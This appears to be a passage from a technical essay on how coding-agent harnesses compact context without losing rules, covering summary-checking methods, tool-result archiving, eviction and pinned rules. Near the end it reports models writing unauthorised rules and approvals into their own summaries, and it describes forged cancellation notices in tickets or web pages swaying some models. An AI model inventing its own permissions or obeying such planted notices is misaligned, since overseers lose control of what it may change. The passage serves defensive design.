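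Rejected options also accumulate over months. The harness can use the *question* field to leave out those that don't concern the current work, but it should always include every active constraint that could apply. Chen's experiments tested only rules, so we can only guess how much the sections on decisions and rejected options help.

### Checking a summary before adopting it

A program can check anything in the task record, such as C1, by searching the new context for its exact text. The rest of the summary needs a model's judgement, and the obvious method is to compare it with the history. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a poor test, because a long history contains far more facts than the agent will use again and the comparison can't show which of them matter.

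Slipstream lets the agent keep working with its full history while a second process writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has taken an average of 2.1 more steps in web research and 3.7 in coding. A judge model checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints that the agent relied on in those steps, and whether it supports the same plan. The harness adopts the summary if it scores at least 7 out of 10; otherwise, the system repairs it using the judge's diagnosis.

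The researchers found one failure with ordinary compaction in which the task was to remove calls to a function from one file and leave them in another. In the summary, this became removing the function everywhere, so the agent broke the code. With the full history, the agent would have left the second file alone and started testing, and a judge could have seen the mismatch.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 30.8% of the problems with Slipstream and 22.0% with ordinary compaction. This was the largest gain in twelve comparisons; the smallest was 1.3 percentage points. Tasks also finished 11% to 40% sooner because the agent no longer waited for summaries. When the researchers kept the parallel process but removed the judge, the time saving remained but the accuracy gain disappeared, so the gain came from the judge. However, these coding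 agents compacted at only 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which gave them many more chances to lose information than a typical coding agent has.

The method can't protect a rule that doesn't come up in those few steps. If the agent spends them fixing the two failing tests, none of its actions involve C1, and a summary without C1 passes. The researchers report that 88% of the compaction errors in coding showed up within three steps, but that figure covers only errors that changed what the agent did. Losing C1 doesn't affect the agent's actions until it reaches the database, perhaps an hour later.

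Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, build a similar comparison into training. They reward a model for writing summaries that leave its later behaviour unchanged. If $h$ is the full history and $\tilde{h}$ the compacted one, training reduces

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{h}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the set of probabilities the model assigns to its possible next outputs, and the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two sets are the same. Another small model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 4.3 percentage points more of SWE-bench Verified than when trained on task success alone. The comparison runs until the next compaction, which is a longer stretch than Slipstream's, but keeping a rule that stays irrelevant throughout still earns no reward. RECAP keeps the task instruction word for word instead of leaving it to the summariser.

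### Removing tool results and finished work

Much of a coding agent's context is tool output that it needed only once. A harness that clears that output first can put off summarising the conversation, which contains the rules and decisions.

*Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents* (Franke, 2026) gives the agent a tool for archiving tool results it has finished with. The agent chooses the results and writes a short note for each. The harness saves the exact originals in an archive and replaces each one with its note and a reference the agent can use to retrieve it. The agent can't archive user messages, system messages or its own messages.

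Franke compared this with keeping everything, using one session of each kind for each task:

| | Keep everything | Archive with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging: final prompt, in tokens | 912,492 | 231,951 |
| Debugging: estimated cost | $4.38 | $1.28 to $1.44 |
| Debugging: time | 29 minutes | 34 minutes |
| Building an application: final prompt, in tokens | 265,965 | 283,105 |
| Building an application: estimated cost | $3.46 | $3.51 to $3.58 |

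The debugging task produced a lot of disposable output, and the largest jump in the first column came from a single browser result of 2.5 million characters. The two sessions didn't receive the same material, so the size of the saving is partly due to chance. Archiving saved nothing on the application, which produced less disposable output. Both debugging sessions passed the main test of the repair. In an earlier browser task, however, archiving used 63% fewer tokens, but the result met 4 of 12 criteria instead of 6.

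Protecting user messages preserves C1 only if a developer typed it. If the agent loaded C1 from the memory store with a tool, C1 is a tool result, and the agent could replace it with a note such as "read the project rules". The harness should exempt such results from replacement. An archived original can also be out of date, because the archive returns the result the agent originally saw rather than running the tool again.

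A simpler version uses a fixed rule to decide what to clear. Salle and colleagues replaced all but the most recent tool outputs with a placeholder, and scores on PaperBench, where agents reproduce published research, stayed close to those with ordinary summaries. Anthropic warns in its documentation for this kind of editing that clearing tool results invalidates the cache (the stored computation for the unchanged start of a prompt). Developers can set a minimum amount to clear each time.

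#### Structured eviction

In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) have the agent divide its work into labelled episodes as it goes, instead of using a summarising model. In an exploratory episode, the agent gathers information and closes the episode with a short description of what it learned. In an action episode, it changes something and lists the exploratory episodes it relied on.

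When the context exceeds its limit, a program removes material in a fixed order. It starts with the oldest finished action episode, since the edited files are still on disk. It removes an exploratory episode only after every action that relied on it has been removed. Within an episode, it strips bulky search results before smaller outputs, and stops as soon as the context fits. It never removes the user's messages. If the context still doesn't fit, the system reports the problem instead of cutting further.

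Nothing in this process can paraphrase C1. But the agent has to label its work correctly throughout. If it leaves out a dependency, the program may discard the reasons for a change while the change is still under discussion. Frequent removals also invalidate the cache, and Semenov and Dorofeev acknowledge that under constant pressure this can cost more than compaction.

The method also handles rejected options poorly. The program discards actions early because their effects remain on disk, but rejecting cookies has no effect there. R1 would be kept only if the agent mentioned it in the description of an exploratory episode, and even that description can eventually be discarded.

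In their main result, one session completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens, about as accurately as separate sessions did. The separate sessions shared no history, so the tasks evidently didn't need it. The result shows that a long session need not become less accurate, but it doesn't test whether eviction preserves a decision that a later task depends on.

### Why agents don't consult a saved copy

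To address information loss in compaction, Salle and colleagues had the harness write the whole message history to a file before each compaction and include the file's location in the summary. This did not clearly beat an ordinary summary on any of the three benchmarks. On PaperBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with the saved file as without it, while GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Some of that drop may be chance, because the test used only two runs on each of three papers.

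The copy could add little on these benchmarks because the agents' work was already on disk, and the scores don't show whether it kept any rules from being lost. Still, there is reason to expect little from the copy in general, because an agent must suspect that something is missing before it can use a saved history. An agent with a failing test has a reason to look up an earlier error message, but an agent whose summary omits C1 has no reason to look for a rule about the database, since the task seems complete without one. The file is also too long to read casually. Compaction in this test began at 160,000 tokens, so reading the whole file would fill the context that the harness had just cleared, and searching it requires knowing what to search for.

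The experiments on stale constraints showed that agents also leave shorter sources unread. In Franke's debugging session, the agent archived 26 tool results and never retrieved any of them. Its notes may have been good enough, or it may not have noticed what they lacked. Franke proposes a test in which the agent can succeed only by recovering an archived detail.

A saved history is useful for audits and for questions like the one about the old login code. For rules, though, the harness has to store the text and insert it into the agent's context.

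### Cancelling a pinned rule

Pinning a rule makes it harder to remove when it should lapse. Suppose the harness keeps its own copy of the March instruction to run the Redis backup script at every deployment, and reinserts it after each compaction. The instruction will then keep coming back all summer, although the script can no longer work. The ordinary way to remove it, marking the record as withdrawn in the memory store, won't help because the harness doesn't read the store.

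The harness should therefore pin the record's identifier and read the record afresh each time:

```python
def context_after_compaction(pins, store, summary, recent):
    rules = [store.get(record_id) for record_id in pins]
    rules = [r for r in rules if r.status != "withdrawn"]
    return [show_with_status(r) for r in rules] + [as_notes(summary)] + recent
```

A rule that needs verification stays in the context with that label.

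charley-oai (2026), in *core*, made a fix of this kind to how Codex restores a compacted history. The harness drops developer messages (instructions from the operator or the harness) that date from an earlier state of the session and inserts new ones based on the current state. Systems that keep every user message have no such step, so they keep both a ban from the morning and the afternoon message that lifts it.

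Cancellation also has to come from someone with the authority to cancel the rule. The model receives everything as text, so a genuine notice from the operator can look exactly like an imitation in a support ticket or on a web page. In Chen's tests, false cancellation notices still swayed some models. Marking the pinned rule more firmly can't fully solve this, because the mark is text too. Chen concludes that operators need a trusted channel outside the text the model reads, and calls this the central open problem for pinning.

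In the web shop, such a channel could be a settings page where a developer logs in and marks C1 as withdrawn. The agent could ask a developer to do this but would have no tool to do it itself. Once C1 is withdrawn, the harness should immediately rebuild the context without it, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to believe a notice about it.

This keeps the list of rules correct, but an agent with C1 in its context could still believe a false notice and change the database. For a rule this important, the harness should also restrict the agent's database account so the agent can't alter production tables until a developer grants permission. The pinned rule is then mainly a reminder to ask before trying.

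### Rules and approvals that only a summary contains

Summaries can also add rules or permissions that nobody gave. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had written unauthorised instructions into their own summaries. After compaction the agent starts from the summary, so an instruction there can look like part of the task.

The harness should therefore treat a rule, approval or decision in a summary as valid only if the record outside the transcript also contains it. If a developer approves the new table for D2, the harness should store that approval as its own record, linked to the developer's message and limited to that one table. When the agent later tries to change a second table, the harness checks the store, finds no approval that covers the change, and makes the agent ask.
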